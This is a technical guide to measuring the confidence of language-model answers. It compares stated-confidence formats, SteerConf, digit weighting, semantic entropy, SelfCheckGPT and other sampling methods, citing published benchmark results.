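TopK makes the model give a rival answer, but the probabilities can add up to more than 1, as they do in the example (1.10). VPD requires them to add up to 1, so any probability given to Seattle has to come from Olympia or from "None of the above", which covers answers the model didn't list.

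Both formats are easier to parse as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The prompts in *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) request a list of candidates with confidences, and its VPD prompt allows fewer than five proposed answers. The VPD reply would look like this:

```json
[
  {"candidate": "Olympia", "confidence": 0.80},
  {"candidate": "Seattle", "confidence": 0.15},
  {"candidate": "None of the above", "confidence": 0.05}
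]
```

The program should check that the numbers sum to 1 and then take the named answer with the highest confidence.

Converting hedging phrases into numbers requires a table of values. Wang and Zhang describe three ways to get one: people assign the values, a program learns them from answers already marked right or wrong, or another language model interprets each phrase in context. They give 0.3 as a possible value for "I am not very sure".

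The separate check usually has only three results. BSDetector, a method that Wang and Zhang describe, scores "correct" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and combines this score with agreement among several sampled answers. Three values are too few for a finely adjustable cut-off, so the check is more useful alongside another score than on its own.

### Which format to use

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared the three numerical formats on several models. The table shows their results for GPT-4.1, a closed model from 2025, on three multiple-choice benchmarks and two open-ended ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy was similar with all three formats.

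| Format | AUROC, multiple choice | ECE | Brier | AUROC, open-ended | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.648 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.679 | 0.277 | 0.288 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 0.734 | 0.178 | 0.197 | 0.705 | 0.186 | 0.240 |
| VPD | 0.760 | 0.136 | 0.163 | 0.718 | 0.100 | 0.210 |

VPD did best on every measure, but on the open-ended questions its Brier score was only slightly better than what you would get by giving every answer the same confidence. GPT-4.1 got about 67% of those questions right, so assigning 0.67 to every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.22. The single number and TopK did worse than that.

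The "None of the above" option mattered most for weak models. Without it, ECE on open-ended questions rose from 0.33 to 0.50 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 0.10 to 0.13 for GPT-4.1. Smaller models more often fail to list the right answer, and when they do, without this option they have to divide all the probability among wrong answers.

VPD works poorly for mathematics. On olympiad problems, the same Qwen3 model got 73.4% right when it gave a single confidence number and 67.0% right with VPD, while AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Wang, Ma and Liu explain that a calculation leads step by step to one result, so the model has no natural list of alternative answers to compare.

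In Wang and Zhang's 24-method benchmark, VPD also did best among the single-call formats, and hedging words came last. GPT-5 mini was a partial exception. On CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage, it got about 95% right, and its single-number confidence ratings had an ECE of 0.01, against 0.10 for VPD. A strong model on easy questions may have little overconfidence for VPD to correct. VPD was still better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.68.

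### SteerConf

In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question under five prompts, from very cautious to very confident, and combine the replies. Despite its name, the method does not use steering vectors.

The middle prompt asks only for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The cautious prompt adds that the decision is important and that the model should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence. The very cautious prompt also tells the model to give low confidence to almost all answers. The two confident prompts mirror these, but warn against giving a right answer with low confidence.

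Let $\mu$ be the mean of the five stated confidences and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Let $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ be the share of the five replies that give the most common answer. The combined score is

$$c = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \kappa_{\text{conf}}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

Suppose the very cautious prompt produces "Seattle" with a confidence of 0.50, the cautious one produces "Olympia" with 0.80, and the other three produce "Olympia" with 0.90. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.155, so $\kappa_{\text{conf}}$ is 0.84. Four of the five answers agree, so $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is 0.8. The combined score is 0.80 × 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.54.

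On seven benchmarks, SteerConf raised GPT-4's average AUROC from 0.655 to 0.811 and lowered its ECE from 0.107 to 0.072. GPT-4 used step-by-step reasoning both with and without SteerConf. Part of the benefit comes from asking the model five times. The table shows averages over five benchmarks and includes a baseline that sends the same prompt five times and measures how well the answers agree.

| Method | GPT-3.5 AUROC | GPT-3.5 ECE | Llama 3 70B AUROC | Llama 3 70B ECE |
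|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, asked once | 0.564 | 0.250 | 0.565 | 0.122 |
| One prompt, asked five times | 0.730 | 0.187 | 0.652 | 0.139 |
| SteerConf | 0.754 | 0.117 | 0.745 | 0.075 |

Repeating the prompt accounts for most of the improvement in ranking for GPT-3.5 and about half for Llama 3. Repeating the prompt and varying it each improved GPT-3.5's calibration by about the same amount, but only varying it improved Llama 3's.

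These models are old, and the formula has a weakness that matters more for newer ones. Neither $\kappa$ can exceed 1, so the combined score cannot exceed the mean. This limit helps when a model is overconfident but hurts when it is already well calibrated. When Wang and Zhang ran SteerConf with GPT-5 mini on CoQA, the model got 96% of the questions right but had an ECE of 0.44. They suspect it reacted too strongly to the most cautious prompt. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.68 when it was asked for a single number, so the scores still ranked answers usefully and mainly needed recalibration.

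SteerConf also needs a rule for choosing which of the five answers to show. Zhou and colleagues use the combined score to pick one of the five prompts and return its answer. This lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Returning the most common answer instead gave 66.8%, with almost the same ECE. It is also simpler, so it looks like the better default.

### Weighting digits by their probability

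A stated "95" hides how close the model came to writing a different number. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, recover this information from log-probabilities. They replace each digit with its average over all ten digits, weighted by probability. With $P_1(d)$ and $P_2(d)$ for the probabilities of digit $d$ in the tens and units places, the confidence in per cent is

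$$c = 10\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P_1(d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P_2(d)$$

Suppose the model writes "95". For the first digit, 9 has a probability of 0.7, 8 has 0.2 and 7 has 0.1, so the weighted average is 8.6, which contributes 86 in the tens place. For the second digit, 5 has a probability of 0.8 and 0 has 0.2, which contributes 4. The weighted confidence is 86 + 4 = 90%.

The formula is an approximation because the API gives the units-digit probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote. It also works only if each digit is a separate token. If the tokenizer treats "95" as one token, the user would have to average over whole numbers instead.

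Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the method on four classification tasks with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Their main measure was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). The curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as an evaluator rejects a growing share, starting with the least confident. Digit weighting raised AUARC from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging the stated confidence over four samples reached 0.734 but took four times the compute.

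The практical benefit of digit weighting is mostly finer resolution. On a set of film reviews, the plain format produced eight distinct confidence values, while digit weighting produced 630. Reaching 98% accuracy with the plain format meant rejecting 39.7% of the answers, because the next lower cut-off gave only 97.9% accuracy. With digit weighting, rejecting 28.1% was enough. Digit weighting barely reduced overconfidence, since ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234.

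The reported gain also depends on how the evaluator draws the curve. With only eight values, the curve has a few widely spaced points. Merdjanovska and colleagues connect the points with steps because no cut-off exists between them. Straight lines would raise the plain format's area to 0.758 and would probably eliminate the advantage of digit weighting.

Digit weighting doesn't work when the provider withholds log-probabilities, because the text "95" is the same whether the first digit had a probability of 0.99 or 0.5. It therefore can't be used with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and probably not with Gemini 4. With GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a user would have to give up reasoning to get finer confidence scores. Merdjanovska and colleagues offer no alternative for models that return only text. Asking for the number several times and averaging the replies roughly approximates digit weighting,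 since each reply is sampled from the distribution that the log-probabilities describe.

### Stated confidence in reasoning models

A reasoning model usually states its confidence after its reasoning and its answer. The reasoning may contain grounds for doubt, such as a failed check, but it may also read like an argument for the answer.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a confidence estimate before and after solving each problem. The later estimate was often better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But Claude's estimates got worse on logic problems, where its ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. On trivia questions, calibration was better and changed less between the two estimates.

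*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as question-answering agents and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was about 98, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Almost all of its scores were between 90 and 100, which leaves only a narrow range in which to set a cut-off. Claude Fable 5's scores covered more of the scale. It was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the "buried" evidence condition.

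The gap was much larger on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis for which it put its chance of success at 50% or higher. Its average forecast was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, and a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored better, at 0.092.

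The selection probably widened the gap, because a model that picks the problems it gives the highest chance of success will tend to pick ones where it has overestimated that chance. The model also made these forecasts before attempting any proof, so they don't measure how well it would have rated a finished one. Still, the results show that letting a model choose its own tasks by predicted success is risky.

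More reasoning helps up to a point. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation, scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50% confidence. On questions that nobody could know the answer to, strong models were underconfident. They tended to state 25%, the lowest value allowed, although their guesses were right much more often than that.

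Stated confidence therefore ranges from nearly calibrated to worse than useless among models released within about a year of each other. A developer who switches models should test stated confidence again, even when the new model is from the same provider.

### Diagnosing a bad score

Clustering is the easiest fault to spot, because it only takes a count of the distinct values. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, the five most common values made up 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated confidences, and 90% with reasoning turned on. Using a scale from 0 to 9 raised the share to 99%, while averaging four samples reduced it to 42%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that reasoning models still gave the same few values for right and wrong answers even after training with RLCR, which rewards accurate confidence.

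A developer can detect overconfidence by comparing the model's average confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers. Recalibration can correct the average, for instance by turning a stated 98 into 82. But if the model gives 98 for nearly every answer, the recalibrated scores will be nearly constant too.

The wording of the prompt can shift every confidence score. With GPT-3.5 and no step-by-step reasoning, Zhou and colleagues' very cautious prompt lowered average confidence by 15 to 26 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The milder of their two confident prompts also lowered it slightly on all seven benchmarks. A cut-off chosen under one prompt is therefore unreliable under another, and needs checking again after even a small edit.

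A high confidence score also doesn't mean that the model will keep its answer when challenged. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally gave higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, but it was extremely prone to changing its answers when told they were wrong. Developers should probably ask for the confidence score before the user can dispute the answer.

The hardest fault to detect is a confidence score that reflects the model's manner of speaking, or how familiar a topic seems, more than whether it knows the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' self-rated confidence with how famous the subject of a question was and with whether the model had got that fact right in an earlier test. GPT-4o's confidence correlated at 0.31 with fame and at 0.21 with correctness. For a Claude model, both correlations were about 0.39.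 Models tended to rate themselves 5 on famous subjects and 3 on obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, correctness explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence.

A model's stated confidence does carry some information about what the model will do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that the stated confidence of four models was poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27. It still helped predict which questions they would decline, after accounting for a separate, calibrated confidence score.

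A developer can test for the fame effect by splitting labelled questions into those about well-known subjects and those about obscure ones, then computing AUROC within each group. If the score ranks answers well overall but its AUROC is near 0.5 within both groups, it mostly measures how famous the subject is.

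## Sampling several answers and comparing them

A model may give different answers to the same question even if it states 95% confidence each time. Sampling methods measure this variation by sending the question several times in separate conversations and scoring how much the answers agree. They need only text access and don't require the model to rate its own confidence.

### From five answers to a score

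Suppose a program asks a model for the capital of Washington State five times and gets "Olympia", "It's Olympia", "The capital is Olympia", "Seattle" and "Spokane". Grouped by meaning, the answers split 3, 1, 1. The simplest confidence score is the share of answers with the most common meaning, here 3/5 or 0.6. Researchers call this self-consistency.

Vote share ignores how the remaining answers divide. Entropy takes the whole split into account. With $p_k$ for the share of answers that have meaning $k$:

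$$U = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

For the 3, 1, 1 split, this gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Higher entropy means more uncertainty. Five identical answers give 0 whether they are right or wrong, so the main weakness of every method that relies on agreement is that it can't detect an error repeated in every answer.

Five answers can split in only seven ways, so the score is coarse.

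| Split of five answers | Vote share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |

Even so, whether all the answers agree can be very informative. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from each of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Claude 4.5 models. When all five answers agreed, they were wrong in 40 of 421 cases (9.5%). When any of them disagreed, the majority answer was wrong in 61 of 99 cases (61.6%).

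Arana and colleagues also tried different cut-offs for declining to answer. Every cut-off up to 0.5 gave the same result, because no split in the table has an entropy between 0 and 0.50. At these cut-offs, the model answered 81% of prompts, and 90.5% of those answers were correct. A cut-off of 0.6 also allowed answers on 4, 1 splits, which raised the share answered to 94% and lowered accuracy to 84%.

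AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also varied by task, from 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on school mathematics to 0.96 on formatting instructions such as "List 3 colors as a JSON array". The formatting figure is less useful than it looks because the program compared replies by checking whether each one obeyed the instruction, which already identified the correct replies.

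### Grouping answers by meaning

A program can compare numbers and multiple-choice letters exactly, but free text is harder to compare because the same answer can be worded differently. Three of the five replies about Washington name the same city, for example, but treating all five as different answers would give an entropy of 1.61.

Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers before counting them. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The program can check this by prompting a language model or using a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller classifier that labels one text as entailing, contradicting or being neutral towards another. It checks both directions because "Olympia has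 been the capital since 1853" entails "Olympia is the capital", but the reverse doesn't hold.

The original method weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. A discrete version counts the answers in each group, as in the 0.95 example, and needs only text. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which are hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary: the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 with ten samples per question, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden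 states. The models were open-weight ones from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about how the methods would compare today.

Mutual entailment can also be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The grouping rule doesn't account for whether the question calls for the exact day.

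Arana and colleagues report that plain answer entropy did about as well as semantic entropy. But their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact matching, so the two scores were bound to be nearly the same. Their result supports skipping the NLI model for numbers and option letters, but is not evidence either way for free text.

### Long answers and SelfCheckGPT

Two biographies of the same person can agree on most facts and differ on one, so a single group label for each is of little use. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores each sentence of an answer separately. The program samples $M$ further answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$ and averages the probability that each one contradicts the sentence $o$. Wang and Zhang write the NLI version as

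$$U(o) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(\text{contradiction} \mid y_i, o)$$

Suppose the sentence is "Darwin published the book in 1859". Four of the five new answers give the same year, and each has a contradiction probability of 0.02. The fifth gives 1869 and has a contradiction probability of 0.97. The score is the average, (4 × 0.02 + 0.97) / 5 = 0.21. A sentence that most of the samples contradicted would score close to 1.

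*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that agreement between samples could outperform token probabilities in the original tests of SelfCheckGPT. One weakness of the method is that its contradiction probability, as Wang and Zhang define it, leaves out the NLI model's "neutral" option. If a sentence gives a publication date, for example, a sample that never mentions the date still has to count for or against the sentence.

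For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues use a language model to split the text into factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the program computes semantic entropy over the new answers and the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, a biography with 20 claims and two questions per claim would need 120 extra answers.

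### Scores from pairwise agreement

Graph-based scores avoid sorting answers into fixed groups. The program compares every pair of answers with an NLI model and records the average entailment probability in both directions, $S_{ij}$. Each answer is a point in a graph, and $S_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between points $i$ and $j$. The degree score is one minus the average strength:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}$$

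If the link between two answers is 1 when they share a meaning and 0 when they don't, the 3, 1, 1 split has 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 links of strength 1 out of 25, counting each answer's link to itself. The score is 1 − 11/25 = 0.56. Another score, EigV, uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph. In this ideal case, it equals the number of meanings, 3.

Graphs have an advantage when answers partly agree. If two answers give BSkyB's full launch date and a third gives only the year, semantic entropy puts the first two in one group and the third in another. A graph can record the link between each full date and the year as 0.5, because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. This lowers the degree score from 0.44 to 0.22.

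Other methods replace the NLI model with embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and measure how close the vectors are. Wang and Zhang found that these methods generally ranked answers less well than NLI-based ones. They suggest that two answers can have similar embeddings and still conflict on a name, date or quantity.

### Rephrased questions

Repeating one wording tests only how much the answers vary under that wording. SPUQ (Sampling with Perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification) also changes the question. It measures how similar each new answer $y_i$ is to the original answer $y_0$, and gives more weight to rephrasings $x_i$ that stay close to the original question $x_0$:

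$$C = \frac{\sum_i \text{sim}(y_0, y_i)\,\text{sim}(x_0, x_i)}{\sum_i \text{sim}(x_0, x_i)}$$

Suppose four rephrasings have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the original question. The first three produce the original answer, with similarity 1, and the last produces a different one, with similarity 0.3. The confidence, weighted by question similarity, is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.18) / 3.2 = 0.87, compared with 0.83 unweighted. The weights reduce the penalty for a different answer when the rephrasing has changed the question's meaning.

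### Rival answers and DiNCo

DiNCo (Distractor-Normalized Coherence) combines agreement between samples with the model's stated confidence in competing answers. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) argue that models are suggestible about subjects they know little about, so presenting a claim raises their confidence in it. In their example, a model might give 60% confidence to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

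DiNCo asks about each rival answer in a separate request. If the program listed all the rivals in one prompt, the model could make the numbers add up by arithmetic, which would hide the inconsistency. The program then divides the confidence in the main answer $f(c_0)$ by the total:

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_c f(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}$$

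The two weights come from an NLI model. The first makes rival answers count less when they duplicate each other, and the second makes them count less when they don't contradict the main answer. The final score is the average of this normalised confidence and the vote share.

If 1980 and 1990 each get a confidence of 0.6 and a third year gets 0.3, the total is 1.5 and the normalised confidence in 1980 is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. If three of five sampled answers are 1980, its vote share is 0.6 and its DiNCo score is 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6.

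DiNCo's results depend on access. The table shows two closed models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions (914 for Gemini).

| Model | Measure | Vote share | DiNCo, text only | DiNCo with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | ECE | 0.220 | 0.161 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4.1 | AUROC | 0.750 | 0.605 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ECE | 0.170 | 0.079 | 0.088 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AUROC | 0.748 | 0.697 | 0.762 |

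With text alone, DiNCo was better calibrated than vote share but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. So vote share would have been better for deciding which answers to withhold.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin report that DiNCo with ten calls was better calibrated than vote share with 100 samples, and used only 32% more compute than vote share with ten samples. The test used an open-weight Qwen3 model and took confidence from token probabilities, so the text-only version may not have the same advantage.

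### Consistent wrong answers

*TrAC* (2026) points out that a unanimous vote gives the same confidence to a solid answer and to a repeated error. In Arana and colleagues' tests, 40 errors were unanimous, about 40% of all errors.

The paper also tested a second attempt with step-by-step reasoning whenever the five answers disagreed. This raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%, the result expected from correcting all 61 errors where the answers disagreed and none of the 40 where they agreed. Retrying every prompt surprisingly gave 100% accuracy, but used 29% more tokens.

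*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which a model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. It tested Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If this pattern continues, comparing samples will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

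Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on a balanced set of correct answers and self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors. The low figures are largely expected, because self-consistent errors are by definition those where the sampled answers agree. But other kinds of detector also did worse on these errors, including classifiers that read the model's hidden states.

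A second model can help detect errors that the first model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. An API user can therefore send the question to another provider's model and treat disagreement as a warning. Wang and Zhang cite work in which even a weaker second model added useful information. However, the 9.6% figure comes from one pair of older models, and two models that learned the same popular misconception will still agree.

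### The 24-method benchmark

Wang and Zhang ran the broadest comparison of these methods in June 2026. They tested 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini. Three of the four datasets had open questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CoQA (questions about a passage). The fourth, TruthfulQA, was multiple-choice. Each test used 500 questions, with another 50 set aside for tuning. For methods that repeat the question, they took five samples at temperature 1.0. GPT-5.1 graded the open answers.

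For four of the verbalised formats described earlier, Wang and Zhang compared asking a question once with asking it five times. They grouped the five answers by meaning and averaged the stated confidence within each group. The table averages over models and, for open questions, over the three datasets.

| Format | Times asked | AUROC, open | ECE, open | Brier, open | AUROC, multiple choice | ECE, multiple choice |
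|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 1 | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.758 | 0.173 |
| Single number | 5 | 0.808 | 0.121 | 0.144 | 0.809 | 0.110 |
| TopK | 1 | 0.746 | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.800 | 0.156 |
| TopK | 5 | 0.820 | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.848 | 0.106 |
| VPD | 1 | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.795 | 0.089 |
| VPD | 5 | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.127 | 0.844 | 0.060 |
| Hedging words | 1 | 0.698 | 0.254 | 0.252 | 0.746 | 0.199 |
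| Hedging words | 5 | 0.790 | 0.146 | 0.158 | 0.782 | 0.161 |

Averaging over five answers improved every format on every measure in the table. On open questions, assigning every answer in a test the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that test, would have given a Brier score of about 0.16. All four formats did worse than that with a single answer, but three clearly beat it after averaging.

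Averaging can worsen calibration when a model is nearly always right. On CoQA, GPT-5 mini's single-number ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.11. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few stray answers lowered the model's confidence, which had been about right before averaging.

The remaining methods appear below, with a dash where Wang and Zhang did not test a method on a type of question.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC, open | ECE, open | Brier, open | AUROC, multiple choice |
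|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | Answers and confidence under five prompts | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.765 |
| DiNCo | Vote share, and confidence in rivals | 0.817 | 0.127 | 0.145 | – |
| Collab | Answers from several role-playing agents | 0.787 | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.734 |
| SelfCheckGPT | The main answer with each sample | 0.783 | 0.151 | 0.160 | – |
| Degree score | All pairs of samples | 0.782 | 0.135 | 0.157 | – |
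| Kernel language entropy | All pairs, through a smoothed graph | 0.781 | 0.133 | 0.158 | – |
| SNNE | All pairs, as an entropy without fixed groups | 0.781 | 0.160 | 0.171 | – |
| EigV | All pairs, through eigenvalues | 0.776 | 0.175 | 0.175 | – |
| BSDetector | Sample agreement and a separate check | 0.776 | 0.173 | 0.172 | – |
| SPUQ | Answers to rephrased questions | 0.776 | 0.145 | 0.163 | – |
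| Eccentricity | How far samples lie from the graph's centre | 0.772 | 0.163 | 0.177 | – |
| SINdex | Embedding groups, weighted by tightness | 0.771 | 0.203 | 0.203 | – |
| SEU | Average embedding similarity | 0.765 | 0.208 | 0.210 | – |
| Semantic entropy | Groups with the same meaning | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.167 | 0.692 |
| PathWeight | Reasoning paths that lead to each answer | 0.760 | 0.188 | 0.184 | 0.629 |
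| Inverse entropy | Changes in questions and in answers | 0.756 | 0.120 | 0.159 | – |
| ArgLLMs | Arguments for and against the answer | 0.721 | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.772 |
| COTA | Individual reasoning steps | 0.698 | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.502 |
| T3 | Explanations written for every option | – | – | – | 0.858 |
| UF | Spread of answers, and loyalty to each option | – | – | – | 0.856 |

On open questions, the two best-ranking methods in this table are hybrids, which combine several signals. But SteerConf leads averaged VPD by only 0.826 to 0.825, and its ECE is almost twice as high. A third hybrid, BSDetector, did slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT, so combining signals doesn't guarantee a better score.

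Semantic entropy, probably the best-known sampling method, ranked near the bottom of the sampling methods. One possible reason is that it gives each question a single score, regardless of which answer the user sees. For the 3, 1, 1 split, that score is 0.95 whether the system shows "Olympia" or "Spokane". SelfCheckGPT instead compares the displayed answer with the samples. But the gap between the two methods is only 0.02, and semantic entropy can take only a few distinct values with five samples. On Qwen3-4B, the AUROC of sampling methods generally rose with more samples.

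The ECE and Brier figures for the pure sampling methods need particular caution because many of these methods produce scores that aren't probabilities, and Wang and Zhang had to convert them before measuring calibration. They use AUROC as the main comparison for these methods.

No method did best on every dataset. Averaged VPD did best on TriviaQA, while SteerConf ranked answers best on HotpotQA and DiNCo ranked them best on CoQA. T3, which needs a fixed list of options, narrowly led on TruthfulQA. On GPT-5 mini, the only closed model, averaged TopK ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.83 across the open datasets. Asking once for a single number gave the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.06.

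The benchmark uses older models and older, easier questions than those users work with in late 2026. GPT-5 mini got nearly 90% of TriviaQA right. On CoQA it made only about 25 mistakes in 500 questions, so a few different answers could change which method came first. The finding that several samples beat one is more likely to hold for newer models and harder questions than the exact ranking of methods is.

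### Code and agents

Wang and Zhang tested only questions with short answers. When the answers are code, they can also be compared by running them. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2026), Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei had models translate questions into database queries. Agreement between samples worked best among the black-box methods, and running the queries added a useful signal, since two queries can look quite different and still return the same rows.

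Agents are harder to score. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reruns the whole task and compares the final messages, the sequences of actions or the full records. Final messages can be compared in the same way as ordinary answers, but an agent's final message is often only its own account of what it did, so two runs could both report a successful refund when only one issued it. Comparing actions avoids this, although Lin and colleagues note that agreement in meaning is harder to define for actions than for text.

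### The cost of extra samples

Five samples cost about five times as much as one answer. Sending the requests in parallel reduces the wait but not the cost. With a reasoning model, each sample also includes its full reasoning, so five one-word answers may use thousands of tokens.

It therefore matters how few samples are enough. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. They combined the vote share with the average confidence stated by the samples that gave the winning answer:

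$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{vote share}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average stated confidence})$$

If two samples give the same answer, with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925. If their answers differ, each has a vote share of 0.5 and the program picks one at random. If it picks the one with a confidence of 0.9, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
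|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Vote share, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining vote share with confidence scores worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Outside mathematics, vote share across eight samples was barely better than asking once for a confidence score. The exact weights made little difference as long as both signals counted. Combining the signals helped least where they already agreed, which happened more often outside mathematics and with more samples.

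API users can reasonably start with two samples plus the model's stated confidence. The models in this test had at most about 30 billion parameters, so the test is worth repeating on a few hundred labelled questions before paying for more samples.

### When the provider fixes the temperature

Agreement between sampled answers depends on temperature as well as on the model's knowledge. In the earlier example of words that follow "So long and thanks for", two independent draws match 33% of the time at temperature 1 and 91% at temperature 0.1, even though the model's logits are identical. A vote share of 0.9 therefore means little without knowing the sampling settings.

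Researchers chose the sampling temperature deliberately in published tests. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, Arana and colleagues used 0.7, and Wang and Zhang used 1.0, with a separate main answer generated at 0.1 for methods that score one. Users of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 can't set the temperature. Repeated answers can still differ because the server still samples, but users can't control by how much.

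When the provider fixes the temperature, a cut-off from a paper won't transfer, so the user has to choose one from labelled answers at the provider's default settings. The user also can't request a low-temperature answer to show, and has to use either the first sample or the majority answer instead. If nearly every question produces unanimous answers, the user can't raise the temperature to reveal uncertainty. Rephrasing the question is then the main way to add variation, although some of the disagreement may come from the new wording.

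## Checking claims against sources

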